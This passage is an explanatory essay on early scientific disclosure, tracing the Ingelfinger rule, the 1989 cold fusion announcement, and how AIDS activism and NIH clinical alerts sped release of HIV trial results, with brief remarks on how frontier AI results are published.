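# Fast disclosure in HIV research and in frontier AI: when does delaying a result cost lives, and when does it protect them?

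## What is "science by press conference", and what is wrong with it?

Science by press conference means announcing research results to the public before other scientists have been able to check them. The phrase is usually a criticism, but AIDS activists replied that patients die when results are withheld until publication. Many AI researchers have a different concern, that releasing even a true result immediately can help people who want to do harm.

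### The phrase and the Ingelfinger rule

Spyros Andreopoulos, a public affairs officer at Stanford University Medical School, gave the practice its name in March 1980, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* titled "Gene Cloning by Press Conference". He was writing about the publicity habits of new biotechnology firms, including Biogen and Genentech. Two months earlier, Biogen had made news with leukocyte interferon, an immune system protein. In an interview on Columbia University's website, one speaker recalls that Biogen had cloned it "at least enough to show that they had some active material", and both speakers remember much publicity.

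The journal that printed the letter already had a policy against early publicity. In 1969 its editor, Franz Ingelfinger, had announced he would not publish a study that its authors had already offered to a book, a newspaper or another journal. Editors from 13 biochemical journals had tried a similar rule earlier, according to *The prehistory of biology preprints*. They met in Vienna in September 1966 and agreed to refuse any article that had circulated as a memo in the Information Exchange Groups, an early system for sharing unpublished papers among biologists.

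Ingelfinger's motive was largely commercial. Barata and Medeiros (2026), in *The scientific journal, beyond experts*, trace the rule to a dispute with *Medical World News*, which had printed a report's content before Ingelfinger's journal could publish it. Ingelfinger dropped the report and was criticized for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Journals Exercise Clout in News Coverage*, he thought that publications sent free to doctors were undercutting his journal, which depended on subscriptions. Marcia Angell, a later editor of the journal, told the newspaper that he acted "largely for self-interested purposes". When critics accused him of stifling medical news, he replied that he did not count coverage in the lay press as prior publication, and on that reading the original rule hardly applied to press conferences.

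Arnold Relman, who became editor in 1977, applied the rule more broadly and defended it on other grounds. In *The Ingelfinger rule*, Relman (1981) described it as a way to discourage authors from spreading their findings through medical newspapers and popular media before the journal printed them. He argued that its purpose was to protect the public from misinformation, because scientists talk "too soon and too expansively" and their results often change or vanish when others investigate. The journal's editors wrote that they believed in the public's right to know but wanted to "take time to make sure that the public is not misled".

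That defense does not cover everything the journal did. Besides the rule for authors, it had an embargo for reporters, who saw articles in advance and promised to hold their stories until publication day. In January 1988 the Reuters news agency broke the embargo on a trial in which male doctors who took aspirin every other day had fewer heart attacks than doctors on a placebo. Powledge recounts in *Face To Face* that Relman suspended the agency's special airmail subscription for six months. The article was about to appear in the journal, so he cannot have been worried about an unchecked claim. In *More on the Ingelfinger rule*, Relman (1988) acknowledged that both policies mainly served the practitioners and researchers who read the journal, though he thought the public benefited too. A rule with a selfish origin can still do good, so this history does not refute the case against early publicity.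 But the rule's defenders came to the public-interest argument second, and that argument needs its own evidence.

### Cold fusion, 1989

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, told a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion powers the sun, and physicists had spent decades and billions of dollars trying to control it at temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had used a glass jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. An electric current drove the deuterium into a palladium electrode. They measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

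Many physicists learned of this from the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. *Fusion in a Flask*, a December 1989 report in the American Institute of Physics' magazine, describes them as astonished and angry. Within two days, Robert Sachs, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (1989), "That makes you suspicious."

The haste came from competition and patent concerns, and had little to do with the public's need to know. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on a related effect, and the two groups had agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March, but Pons and Fleischmann sent theirs early. University administrators then staged the press conference to protect patent claims, according to Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024).

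Hundreds of laboratories tried to repeat the experiment without knowing how Pons and Fleischmann had done it. Some researchers estimated the size of the cell from newspaper photographs of the two men holding it. A Caltech group had to guess an ingredient of the solution and was wrong at first. At MIT, a team of nearly 40 people started each day by "reviewing the rumors". Several groups announced confirmations, mostly by press release, like the original announcement. Labinger and Weininger note in *Controversy in Chemistry* that some soon had to retract them. On 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis reported finding no excess heat and showed how an experimenter could measure heat that was not there.

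The claim also conflicted with known physics. Fusion of deuterium should release neutrons in proportion to the heat, but a US Department of Energy panel found that the reported neutrons were too few by a factor of about 10<sup>12</sup>. *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994) quotes a nuclear physicist at Caltech who made the same point on the evening of the press conference: "If it were true, they'd both be dead." The panel reported in November that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It used an estimate of $40 million for the worldwide cost of the search.

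This is the textbook case so far, except that Fleischmann and Pons had submitted their paper to a journal before they announced the result. The printed version, *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (Fleischmann and Pons, 1989), shows that the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* received the paper on 13 March and a revised version on 22 March, the day before the press conference. Krivit (2006), in slides on a cold fusion news site, adds that the authors also learned of its acceptance on 22 March. The slides alone would be thin evidence, but the printed dates fit them. The opening statement at a House committee hearing on 26 April, recorded in *Recent Developments in Fusion*, was therefore wrong to place the announcement before any submission to a journal.

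Pons and Fleischmann had therefore formally met the usual demand, since they had an accepted paper when they announced their result. The journal had accepted it after nine days, but it contained a serious error. Within two months, other scientists had shown that the gamma-ray signal it offered as a sign of fusion came from a fault in the measurement. When *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, asked for more details about a shortened version, the two chemists replied that they were too busy and withdrew it. In March 1989, the wider profession lacked a description of the work good enough to test.

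Some researchers still dispute the verdict. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that mainstream science dismissed cold fusion far too quickly, and point to recent government funding in the United States and Europe. Some of them work in the field, and they call their own history partial. The energy department's panel also conceded that it could not declare every claim disproved. But even if there was a real effect, the way it was announced made it harder to find. Goodstein, who had friends in both camps, thought the field had "squandered" its respectability in those first weeks, after which its papers almost never reached refereed journals and its members stopped criticizing one another.

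### The complaint as an argument

Put as an argument, the complaint has three premises:

1. Unchecked claims are often false.
2. Early publicity serves the announcer.
3. Waiting costs little.

Conclusion: scientists should let others check a result before they announce it to the public.

Cold fusion and the retracted confirmations that followed support the first premise, but notorious cases cannot show how often unchecked claims fail. People use the phrase "science by press conference" when an announcement collapses, and rarely count the early announcements that hold up. Resnik, in *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, cites a study in which 73% of papers posted online before review later appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Published papers can still be wrong, as the gamma rays show, but the figure does not suggest that most unreviewed work is rubbish.

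The evidence for the second premise is good. A month after the press conference, the president of the University of Utah suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million toward a cold fusion institute. In Italy, the physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi found bursts of neutrons in a similar experiment at a national agency that had gone four months without funding. The agency's head wanted a press conference. Scaramuzzi agreed only on condition that he first give a full technical seminar to other scientists, and within days of the publicity parliament had approved the agency's money. Such a motive doesn't make a claim false, but it makes the announcer's confidence poor evidence, since the announcer gains from sounding confident whether or not the result is right. Journals have a financial interest too, because a journal that gets the news first is worth more to its subscribers and advertisers.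 By the Los Angeles Times' account, the *New England Journal*'s annual profits rose from under $400,000 to about $20 million in some twenty years.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which gets the least attention. Without it, the other two show that early announcement does harm, but not whether silence does more. The premise was plainly true for cold fusion. The Utah experiment could not have supplied anyone with useful energy that spring, and a few more months of private work would have harmed few people, if any. In medicine, delaying a true result can allow a great deal of harm that earlier knowledge would have prevented, and publication usually takes several months or more after submission. The *New England Journal* came to allow exceptions. Resnik lists three: abstracts and posters at scientific meetings, testimony to government committees, and findings that health authorities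 judge too urgent to hold back. An editor who grants the last of these accepts that the third premise is false in some cases, and AIDS activists would say it was false for AIDS as a whole.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Messinger and colleagues quote, points out that how much certainty people should demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is worse. A criminal court demands more certainty and so lets some guilty people go. Making every result wait for full checking suits a field where false alarms are harmful and delays are not.

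### What peer review checks

The complaint is that results are announced before they have been checked, which in practice means before peer review. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to experts, who advise whether to accept it and what to change. Angell told the Los Angeles Times that at least two outside experts and a statistical consultant read each paper at the *New England Journal*. The journal accepted fewer than 10% of the roughly 2,500 research papers it received each year, and 90% of those it printed were significantly revised. Reviewers examine how the researchers designed the study, how they chose the people in it, and whether the conclusions go further than the data.

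Reviewers do not repeat the experiment and usually do not see the raw data, which is why Lawrence Altman, a medical writer at the *New York Times*, told the same newspaper that peer review was "just another name for editing". That is too harsh, since a good reviewer catches a missing control group or a wrong statistical test, and Maddox's questions were enough to keep the cold fusion paper out of *Nature*. But reviewers rely on what the authors tell them, so they can easily miss fraud. Barata and Medeiros cite the 1998 article in *The Lancet* in which Andrew Wakefield linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and which later proved fraudulent. Reviewers also have trouble judging surprising claims. Europhysics News' *Electro-Chemical Induced Fusion* (1989) complained of having to learn about the Utah work from newspapers, but admitted that referees are not always perceptive when a phenomenon goes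 "against all experience". Altman's *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review* (1996) observed that people seldom discussed these limits openly.

The stronger check is replication, in which other scientists repeat the work. It could begin only because the cold fusion claim was public, and it ended the affair within weeks. Relying on rumors and photographs made replication slower and more expensive than necessary.

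### Four things a scientist can disclose

"Disclosure" covers several different acts, and a good deal of the quarrel over early announcement comes from running them together.

| | A drug trial | Cold fusion on 23 March 1989 | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | The drug lowers the death rate | Fusion in a jar, on the evening news | A model can find a certain kind of software flaw |
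| The evidence for it | Patient data and statistics | Sketchy | Test scores, records of the model's output |
| The method | Dose, schedule, choice of patients | Too incomplete to repeat | Training procedure, prompts, code |
| The usable product | The drug | None | The trained model, or a working tool |

A scientist can release any of these without the others, and each matters to different people. A doctor whose pharmacy already stocks the drug can act on little more than the dose and the fact that it works. A physicist can do almost nothing with a result without the method. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, researchers often announced findings at press conferences. That may have saved time, according to *The Scientific Response to a Pandemic*, but newspaper reports lacked the technical detail other researchers needed to use the findings. The Utah announcement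 had the same fault in a worse form, because it gave the public the most exciting item on the list without the ones scientists needed to test it.

### How AI results reach the public

AI researchers seldom wait for a journal to publish a result before they make it public. Computer scientists, like physicists and mathematicians, have put preprints online since the late 1980s, as Resnik notes. A preprint is a complete paper posted before any review, which spreads the finding quickly, establishes who had it first, and lets colleagues comment. By 2017 very few journals in any field still refused papers that had been posted as preprints, according to *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission*. Most AI papers that are peer reviewed go to conferences, and other groups have often read the preprint and built on it before the reviewers finish.

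The companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also publish results on their own websites, and some have had to retract an announcement. They usually issue a safety report with a major new model, often called a "system card", which describes what the model can do, how it behaved in tests for dangerous abilities, and what safeguards the company has added. Outside evaluators contribute some of the tests, but the company decides what the report includes and when to publish it, much as the University of Utah did in 1989.

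Whether this counts as science by press conference depends on which of the four things comes out. A preprint with full methods and code lets other scientists start checking the same day, which is more than Pons and Fleischmann offered, even though their paper had been accepted. A company post that reports a striking ability but leaves out how the model acquired it gives scientists much less to check. In AI, though, the details that let outsiders check a result can also let them use it, a problem the cold fusion experiment did not raise.

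## Why did AIDS activists demand early disclosure, and what did delay cost?

In the late 1980s, a few months could be most of the time a person with AIDS had left, so waiting could do more harm than critics of early publicity assume. HIV destroys the immune system, and people with AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection, usually died of other infections that a healthy body would have controlled. The most common of these was Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal infection of the lungs. Before effective HIV drugs and preventive treatment became widely available, 70% to 80% of people with AIDS developed it, with a death rate of roughly 20% to 40%, according to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of adjuvant glucocorticoid therapy for Pneumocystis pneumonia (PCP)*.

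### The activists' argument

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, was a protest group founded in New York in 1987. In June 1989, it took its research program to the international AIDS conference in Montreal. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) accused the managers of American AIDS research of pursuing "profits, patents and prestige", and drug companies of "hoarding information on life-saving treatments" during a pandemic. It argued that people were getting sicker and dying while drugs with strong signs of benefit stayed out of reach.

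This came from a disagreement about whether it is worse to approve a dangerous drug or to hold back a good one. From 1962, American law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Regulators came to think that approving a dangerous drug was worse, as the National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* explains. That made sense for patients who could live with their illness while they waited, but many people with AIDS could not, and they were willing to take risks that the rules did not allow. At a government hearing in early 1989, about fifty activists dangled their watches in front of the committee, according to *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of AIDS activism.

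The activists also thought doctors and patients could use a finding long before it appeared in a journal. They had some grounds for this, because they were already passing on treatment information. By 1988 people with AIDS had their own treatment newsletters, as well as "buyers clubs" that obtained unapproved drugs for members. The director of one New York club, a trained opera singer, told an interviewer that doctors now phoned every day for advice. Epstein judges that these groups often knew more about AIDS than the average practicing physician.

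Activists still wanted results checked. Project Inform, a San Francisco group, taught its readers to ask who had done a study, where it had appeared, how many people took part and what the researchers had compared the drug with. Epstein finds this advice surprisingly conventional. The group said it differed from scientists mainly over the pace of research and how much certainty was needed before patients could have a treatment.

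The rules of clinical trials gave the activists another argument, though they did not always make it in these terms. Doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments at random only while nobody knows which treatment is better. To keep the researchers from learning which treatment is ahead, an independent monitoring board reviews the data as they come in, and it can recommend stopping the trial once the answer is clear. If it does so because the untreated patients are doing worse, it has decided that doctors can no longer ethically withhold the treatment from the few hundred people enrolled. It is then hard to justify making thousands of similar patients outside the trial wait for a journal to publish the result.

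The charge about careers is harder to assess. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and under the Ingelfinger rule, a researcher who spoke too soon could lose a place in a leading journal. A researcher could therefore stay quiet to protect a career, without wishing to harm patients. But ACT UP directed its accusation of hoarding at drug companies, and its remedy was a public register that would list every trial when it began, which would reveal that the research existed but not what it had found. Only one of the agenda's twelve principles was mainly about information. Most of the others concerned access to drugs, the design of trials and who could join them. The demand for faster results became explicit later. *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), a report by Treatment Action Group, which grew out of ACT UP, recommended that researchers analyze and publish clinical trials faster.

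The activists persuaded their most important opponent, Anthony Fauci, on some points. Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the government's AIDS trials. In 1989 he told the Washington Post that much of their criticism was "absolutely valid". Thirty-five years later he told Lederman and Greenspan (2024), in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, that once he ignored the theatrics, the activists were "making perfect sense". Both remarks were about rigid trials, slow regulators and patients' exclusion from decisions. He did not concede that his institute had been slow to report its findings.

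### The exchange of May 1990

On 16 May 1990 Fauci sent colleagues a point-by-point reply to ACT UP's charges, *NIAID Responds to ACT UP Allegations and Demands* (Fauci, 1990). By his summary, one charge was that useful findings from the institute's trials took months to reach clinical practice. The examples were the findings that AZT, the first approved HIV drug, helped people who had no symptoms yet and that a lower dose worked as well as the standard one.

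NIAID called the charge inaccurate. Both findings had come from ACTG 019, a trial of AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms, which the monitoring board had stopped early. Within two weeks, NIAID said, it had sent thousands of doctors and professional organizations a note summarizing the results, including the finding that lower doses were equally effective and less toxic. NIAID also described a more recent case, in which a board had stopped a trial in AIDS patients who had recovered from cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The trial showed that fluconazole, a pill, prevented relapses as well as the standard intravenous drug and was less toxic. NIAID said it "immediately" wrote to some 18,000 doctors, then issued a press release a week later.

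ACT UP was complaining about when patients got better treatment, while NIAID was reporting when it sent letters. Both could be right, since a doctor can receive a notice and not read it, or read it and wait for the full article. NIAID gave no figures on how many doctors changed their prescriptions, and the charge as NIAID quoted it did not include how many months had passed. NIAID's defense also covered only trials that a board had stopped early, so it left out how quickly doctors heard about trials that ran to their planned end.

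Still, if NIAID's dates are right, it did not withhold these two results for months. NIAID also showed that a government institute could tell doctors about a trial well before a journal published it. Later trials cast doubt on the lasting benefit of early AZT, so whether doctors should have acted on that finding is a separate question.

Patients also needed to hear about drugs that did not work. Around 1984, according to the American Journalism Review, rumors spread among people with HIV that two drugs sold over the counter abroad, one of them ribavirin, delayed the disease. Martin Delaney, who went on to lead Project Inform, smuggled both into the country and distributed them at cost. By 1990 NIAID could report that ribavirin had no effect on the virus and seemed to damage white blood cells, and that dextran sulfate and AL 721, also popular with patients, did not work. This is awkward for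 the activists, some of whom had supplied a useless drug in good faith, but it also supports their case for early disclosure, because patients were going to take something and, without results, relied on rumor to choose.

### Steroids for Pneumocystis pneumonia

The use of corticosteroids for Pneumocystis pneumonia is a more serious test of ACT UP's complaint. Corticosteroids are cheap drugs that reduce inflammation, and hospitals had stocked them for decades. Antibiotics kill the fungus that causes the pneumonia, but the dying organisms inflame the lungs, so less oxygen gets into the blood. Steroids can limit that damage. Many doctors were nervous about using them because they also suppress the immune system, which was already badly weakened in these patients.

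The largest trial, conducted in California, enrolled 333 people with AIDS and pneumonia at six centers (Bozzette, Sattler and colleagues, 1990, *A controlled trial of early adjunctive treatment with corticosteroids for Pneumocystis carinii*). Everyone received standard treatment, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to take steroids as well, starting with the equivalent of 40 milligrams of prednisone twice a day. The trial was unblinded, meaning patients and doctors knew who was on steroids.

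Among the 251 patients with confirmed or presumed pneumocystis, the risk of death within 31 days was 11% with steroids and 23% without, and the risk of respiratory failure was 14% with steroids and 30% without. By day 84, the risk of death was 16% with steroids and 26% without. Patients on steroids had more herpes sores (26% against 15%) but no increase in other infections, which had been the main worry. The researchers could not show a benefit in mild cases.

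This was a large effect from a drug that any hospital could give the same day. But the other trials were small, and their results were not all consistent. The death counts in the table come from *Adjunctive corticosteroids for Pneumocystis jiroveci pneumonia in patients with HIV infection* (Briel, Boscacci and colleagues, 2005), a later meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of several trials.

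| Trial | Deaths with steroids | Deaths without | State of the evidence in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 9 of 19 (56 days) | 9 of 22 | Not published in full |
| Vancouver | 1 of 18 (30 days) | 0 of 19 | Stopped early |
| California | 13 of 123 (31 days) | 28 of 128 | Complete |
| Miami | 3 of 12 (28 days) | 9 of 11 | Stopped early |
| Europe | 2 of 30 (34 days) | 9 of 29 | Not yet complete |

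The San Francisco trial found no benefit, perhaps because it accepted very sick patients regardless of how long they had already been on antibiotics. A Vancouver trial, reported in *Corticosteroids prevent early deterioration in patients with moderately severe Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia* (Montaner, Lawson and colleagues, 1990), found that steroids stopped patients from getting worse in the first days, but it was far too small to measure any effect on deaths.

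The University of California and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that includes NIAID, convened a panel of experts that reviewed these five trials. The panel recommended steroids for patients whose blood oxygen had fallen below a set level, which in practice meant moderate and severe cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the panel's statement on 22 November 1990, together with the California and Miami trials. Some of the panel's evidence was unfinished, but its recommendation turned out to be right. Briel and colleagues added a sixth trial, published in 1995, and found that steroids cut deaths in the first month by 46%.

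Some of the evidence was public 144 days before the panel's statement, when the Vancouver trial appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 July 1990. The same issue had an editorial on the question, Kovacs and Masur's *Are corticosteroids beneficial as adjunctive therapy for pneumocystis pneumonia in AIDS?* (1990). Most doctors could not read the California trial, by far the largest of the five, until November.

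The length of the gap is uncertain without the date of the panel's decision and the date of any earlier letter to doctors. Briel and colleagues, who re-examined the panel's evidence, do not give the decision date, and the government's online list of clinical alerts starts too late to help, in January 1991.

It is also uncertain whether a journal's rule caused the delay. Two months after the statement appeared, NIH brought together 25 researchers, officials, editors and journalists to discuss the early release of trial results. The Cancer Letter covered the meeting in *Cancer Society, Centers Explore Collaboration On Public Issues, Education, Information Activities*. Arnold Relman, who had just retired as editor of the *New England Journal*, said the journal would set aside both the Ingelfinger rule and its embargo when it, the authors and the sponsoring agency agreed that a finding was urgent.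 He added that it could usually review such a paper in one to three weeks. If his account was accurate, the rule did not prevent an early notice about steroids.

But a rule can slow people down even when the editor would have waived it. Speakers at the meeting said investigators feared that early release would prevent them from publishing. Michael Bracken, a Yale epidemiologist, called the journals' policy on advance summaries "a real source of confusion". A researcher who doesn't know about an exception, or doesn't want to risk asking for one, will wait. This may have happened with steroids, which is plausible but not documented.

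### What a month of delay cost

The cost of delay is the harm that earlier knowledge of a true result would have prevented. For a treatment that saves lives, a simple formula gives a rough figure:

**Deaths per month of delay = new cases per month × share of patients eligible × absolute fall in mortality × share of doctors who would have changed practice**

The absolute fall in mortality is the difference between the two death rates, in percentage points. In the California trial it was 12 points, from 23% to 11%. The last term is needed because news of a treatment saves no lives if doctors ignore it or already use the treatment.

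The panel estimated that the United States would have 40,000 cases of Pneumocystis pneumonia in 1990, or about 3,300 a month. Briel and colleagues put average mortality in the first month at 25% without steroids. They estimated that steroids reduced it by 46%, or 11.5 percentage points, which means one death prevented for every nine patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is about 5 to 15.5 points.

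The other two terms are guesses. Steroids helped patients with moderate or severe disease, and 30% to 70% seems a reasonable range for the share of patients who had it. A little evidence from cancer helps in estimating the share of doctors who would have changed their practice. In May 1988 the National Cancer Institute sent out an alert about drug treatment after breast cancer surgery, and about 60% of the doctors who replied to a later survey said it gave them enough information to make a clinical decision. The share for steroids would probably be lower, because doctors who have enough information to decide may not change their practice, and some had already been giving steroids.

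| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US cases per month | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | Panel's estimate |
| Share eligible | 30% | 50% | 70% | Assumption |
| Absolute fall in mortality | 5.25 points | 11.5 points | 15.5 points | Briel and colleagues |
| Share of doctors who would have changed practice | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumption |
| **Deaths per month of delay** | **about 10** | **about 77** | **about 220** | Estimate |

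The middle column gives 3,333 × 0.5 × 0.115 × 0.4, or about 77 deaths for each month that doctors did not have the news. A five-month delay would have led to about 380 deaths, with a range from about 50 to about 1,100. Five months is only an illustration, but it is close to the 144 days between the Vancouver paper and the panel's statement. It is also close to the 174 days that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* took on average to publish a paper after receiving it, according to its editor, George Lundberg.

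These are estimates, and nobody can identify the individual patients. The range is wide because the low column uses the pessimistic value for every uncertain term and the high column uses the optimistic one. The size of the drug's effect is also less certain than the pooled figure suggests. When Briel and colleagues looked only at trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting steroids, deaths fell by 26% instead of 46%, and the confidence interval included no effect. With that figure, the middle estimate drops to about 43 deaths a month. Tang and colleagues' pooled result implies a fall of about 13 percentage points at the same starting mortality, which gives about 87 deaths a month. But they included non-randomized studies and trials in children, and combined deaths over different lengths of time, so their figure is a weaker guide to adult patients in 1990.

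The formula also counts deaths in the first month but leaves out how long the survivors lived, so it can't settle how to value that time. Many people with AIDS who survived pneumonia in 1990 died of something else within a few years. Activists would say those years mattered a great deal, and some patients lived long enough to receive the much better drugs that arrived in the mid-1990s.

The same arithmetic helps correct exaggerated claims of harm. Vincent DeVita, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, defended the 1988 breast cancer alert by citing a "window of opportunity", the time an agency can wait before most current patients have passed the point where the news could help them. DeVita said that if the institute had waited several months for the journal, 50,000 women would have passed through that window. That figure is only the first term of the formula multiplied by the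 length of the delay. The number of women harmed would be that figure multiplied by the share who were eligible, the benefit of treatment and the share whose doctors would have acted on the news. The result would be much smaller than 50,000, though it might still be large enough to justify the alert.

Small delays therefore matter most when a disease is common and quickly fatal, and the treatment is very effective and already available to doctors. Steroids in 1990 met all of these conditions. Announcing a new drug early would have done little immediate good for patients outside the trial if no pharmacy could supply it. The formula also depends on the result being true. If the treatment is harmful, it raises mortality, and every doctor who adopts it quickly adds to the harm.

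### Clinical alerts

A clinical alert is a short official notice that gives doctors a trial's main finding before the journal article appears. NIH institutes had already been mailing such notices, including the 1988 breast cancer alert and NIAID's notes on AZT and fluconazole, when the National Library of Medicine began putting them online in January 1991. The library's *NIH Clinical Alerts and Advisories* says they are for findings from NIH-funded trials whose release could significantly affect illness and death.

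Five of the first eleven alerts, from January 1991 to September 1994, concerned people with HIV. The first reported on antibody infusions to prevent serious bacterial infections in children with the virus, and another, in October 1991, was about preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia from coming back. Later alerts often announced bad news. In July 2002, for example, NIH told doctors it had stopped a trial of estrogen plus progestin because the hormones raised the risk of breast cancer.

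Not all doctors welcomed the notices. When the National Cancer Institute surveyed about 11,300 doctors who had received the 1988 alert, fewer than half replied. Of those who did, 40% said the alert had not given them enough information to make a clinical decision, and a third thought the institute should have waited for a peer-reviewed journal to publish the findings. One doctor wrote that he was "outraged". Lundberg called the alert premature and said it had confused him. The trials behind it had followed women for only three to four years, which is short for breast cancer.

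This is mixed evidence for the activists' claim that doctors could act on a summary. Most of those who answered thought they could. But the trials had tested both chemotherapy and the hormone drug tamoxifen, in different groups of women, and the treatments had side effects that many patients might reasonably want to avoid. Richard Simon, a statistician at the institute, told the 1991 meeting that doctors cannot simply infer who should receive a treatment from a monitoring board's decision to stop a trial. The steroid finding would have been easier to summarize, since it involved only one cheap drug, a threshold for blood oxygen and a schedule of doses.

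Relman wanted advance notices to present the data and the reasonable interpretations instead of announcing the one right treatment. The journals' rules made that difficult, because a detailed notice might count as prior publication. He proposed that an institute write its own version of the paper, which would not hurt the authors' chances of publication if the journal had agreed to early release. The journal would also hand over the final manuscript three to eight weeks before publication. But Relman added that editors had to agree, and would not waive their rules just because a government review board thought a finding was urgent. A private journal therefore kept some control over when a public agency could safely tell doctors about taxpayer-funded research, and participants at the meeting expected arguments over who was better placed to judge.

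They also disagreed about who should hear first. Several doctors wanted physicians to get the news before the press, so that patients would not come in with questions nobody could answer. Victor Cohn of the Washington Post replied that reporters would find out anyway and print a less accurate version, and Fauci agreed that keeping the news from the press was unrealistic. Relman, the longest-serving defender of the Ingelfinger rule, came close to ACT UP's position on this point. He said that most physicians do not read any journal regularly, and that NIH should write to every practicing doctor about an urgent finding.

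### HIV trials announced early

Fauci's reply of May 1990 mentioned a trial, due to start that year, of whether AZT could stop a pregnant woman from passing HIV to her child. Researchers gave AZT or a placebo to women during pregnancy and labor, and to their babies for six weeks after birth. An interim analysis found that about 25% of the babies in the placebo group had HIV, compared with about 8% in the AZT group. NIAID issued a clinical alert on 22 February 1994. The *New England Journal* published the full article on 3 November, more than eight months later.

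Doctors could act on the alert because AZT was already on the market and the treatment schedule was clear. Treatment prevented about 170 infections in babies for every 1,000 births to women who took the drug. The article confirmed the alert's findings in November, but by then most women who were pregnant when the alert came out had given birth. If the result had been withheld until publication, they would not have heard it while they were pregnant.

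Three more recent trials show how the practice has developed.

| Trial | Announced | Journal article online | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZT in pregnancy | 22 February 1994 | 3 November 1994 (print) | 254 days |
| HPTN 052 | 12 May 2011 | 18 July 2011 | 67 days |
| START | 27 May 2015 | 20 July 2015 | 54 days |
| Lenacapavir in women | 20 June 2024 | 24 July 2024 | 34 days |

HPTN 052 tested whether treating a person with HIV protects that person's sexual partner. The trial followed 1,763 couples in which one partner had the virus. Half of the infected partners started treatment at once, and the others waited until their immune systems had weakened. When the monitoring board reviewed the data in April 2011, it counted 28 infections that genetic tests had traced to the partner in the study. Only one was in the group that started treatment immediately. Two weeks later, NIH announced a 96% reduction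 in risk. The final analysis, published in 2016 after several more years of follow-up, found a 93% reduction.

START tested whether starting treatment at once, rather than waiting, was better for the infected person's own health. It enrolled 4,685 people whose immune systems were still in good condition. NIH's announcement in May 2015 reported 41 cases of serious illness or death in the immediate group and 86 in the group that waited. The July article reported 42 and 96, a slightly stronger result. That September, the World Health Organization recommended treatment for everyone with HIV, whatever the state of their immune system.

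The lenacapavir trial tested a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV infection in young women and adolescent girls in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 participants who received it acquired HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 assigned an established daily pill. This time the manufacturer, Gilead, announced the result, and it had an obvious commercial interest in good news. The article published 34 days later gave the same numbers.

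These cases are included because they held up, so they do not show that early announcements are usually right. Unlike cold fusion, each was a randomized trial with a plan written in advance, and an independent monitoring board had examined the data before anyone spoke to the public. A board sees patients' results as they accumulate, which is more than a journal's reviewers normally see. The public heard the news before peer review but after other scientists had checked it. By the definition used for science by press conference, these announcements are at most borderline cases.

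The gap has also become much shorter, which weakens the old conflict between journals and patients. Publishing the lenacapavir results earlier would have made little difference to most people at risk, because American regulators did not approve the injection for prevention until June 2025, almost a year after the article. Women outside the trial waited longer for the drug than for the published results.

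## When did early disclosure in HIV research mislead people?

Journals later confirmed some HIV trial results that NIH had announced early. But from 1984 onward, officials and researchers also announced findings that were premature, incomplete or much less certain than they sounded. Some had almost no evidence behind them. Others came from large randomized trials with independent monitoring boards, and these are harder to reconcile with the activists' argument.

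### The virus and the vaccine, 1984

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health and human services, told a press conference that scientists in Robert Gallo's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute had found the probable cause of AIDS. They called the virus HTLV-III, and it is now known as HIV. Heckler said she hoped a blood test would be widely available within about six months and a vaccine would be "ready for testing in about two years" (statement reproduced in McGinnis, 1984).

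The central claim about the virus was right, and the evidence for it was good. Four papers from Gallo's laboratory came out in May, according to the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*. Scientific American's *Scientists behaving badly* puts the gap between announcement and publication at a month, but McGinnis enclosed the papers on 9 May, so the gap was at most 16 days. Heckler was wrong to call the virus a variant of a known human cancer virus, and a French team led by Luc Montagnier, which had isolated the virus in 1983, was angry that the announcement slighted its work. Regulators licensed the blood test in March 1985, after a little over ten months instead of six.

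The vaccine forecast had no data behind it. Heckler's text promised only a candidate vaccine to test in two years, and the first American trial of one began in 1987, about a year late. People often remember the forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine, and the Office of NIH History describes it that way. Heckler didn't defend herself by pointing out the difference. In an interview quoted by National History Day, she recalled asking Gallo how long a vaccine would take. He said two years, she repeated it, and it "turned out to be totally incorrect". Four decades later there is still no licensed HIV vaccine.

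The forecast gave patients nothing to take, so it is hard to identify anyone it injured. It probably raised hopes and somewhat reduced trust in the government. Heckler could have announced the virus just as quickly without the forecast.

### Cyclosporine, 1985

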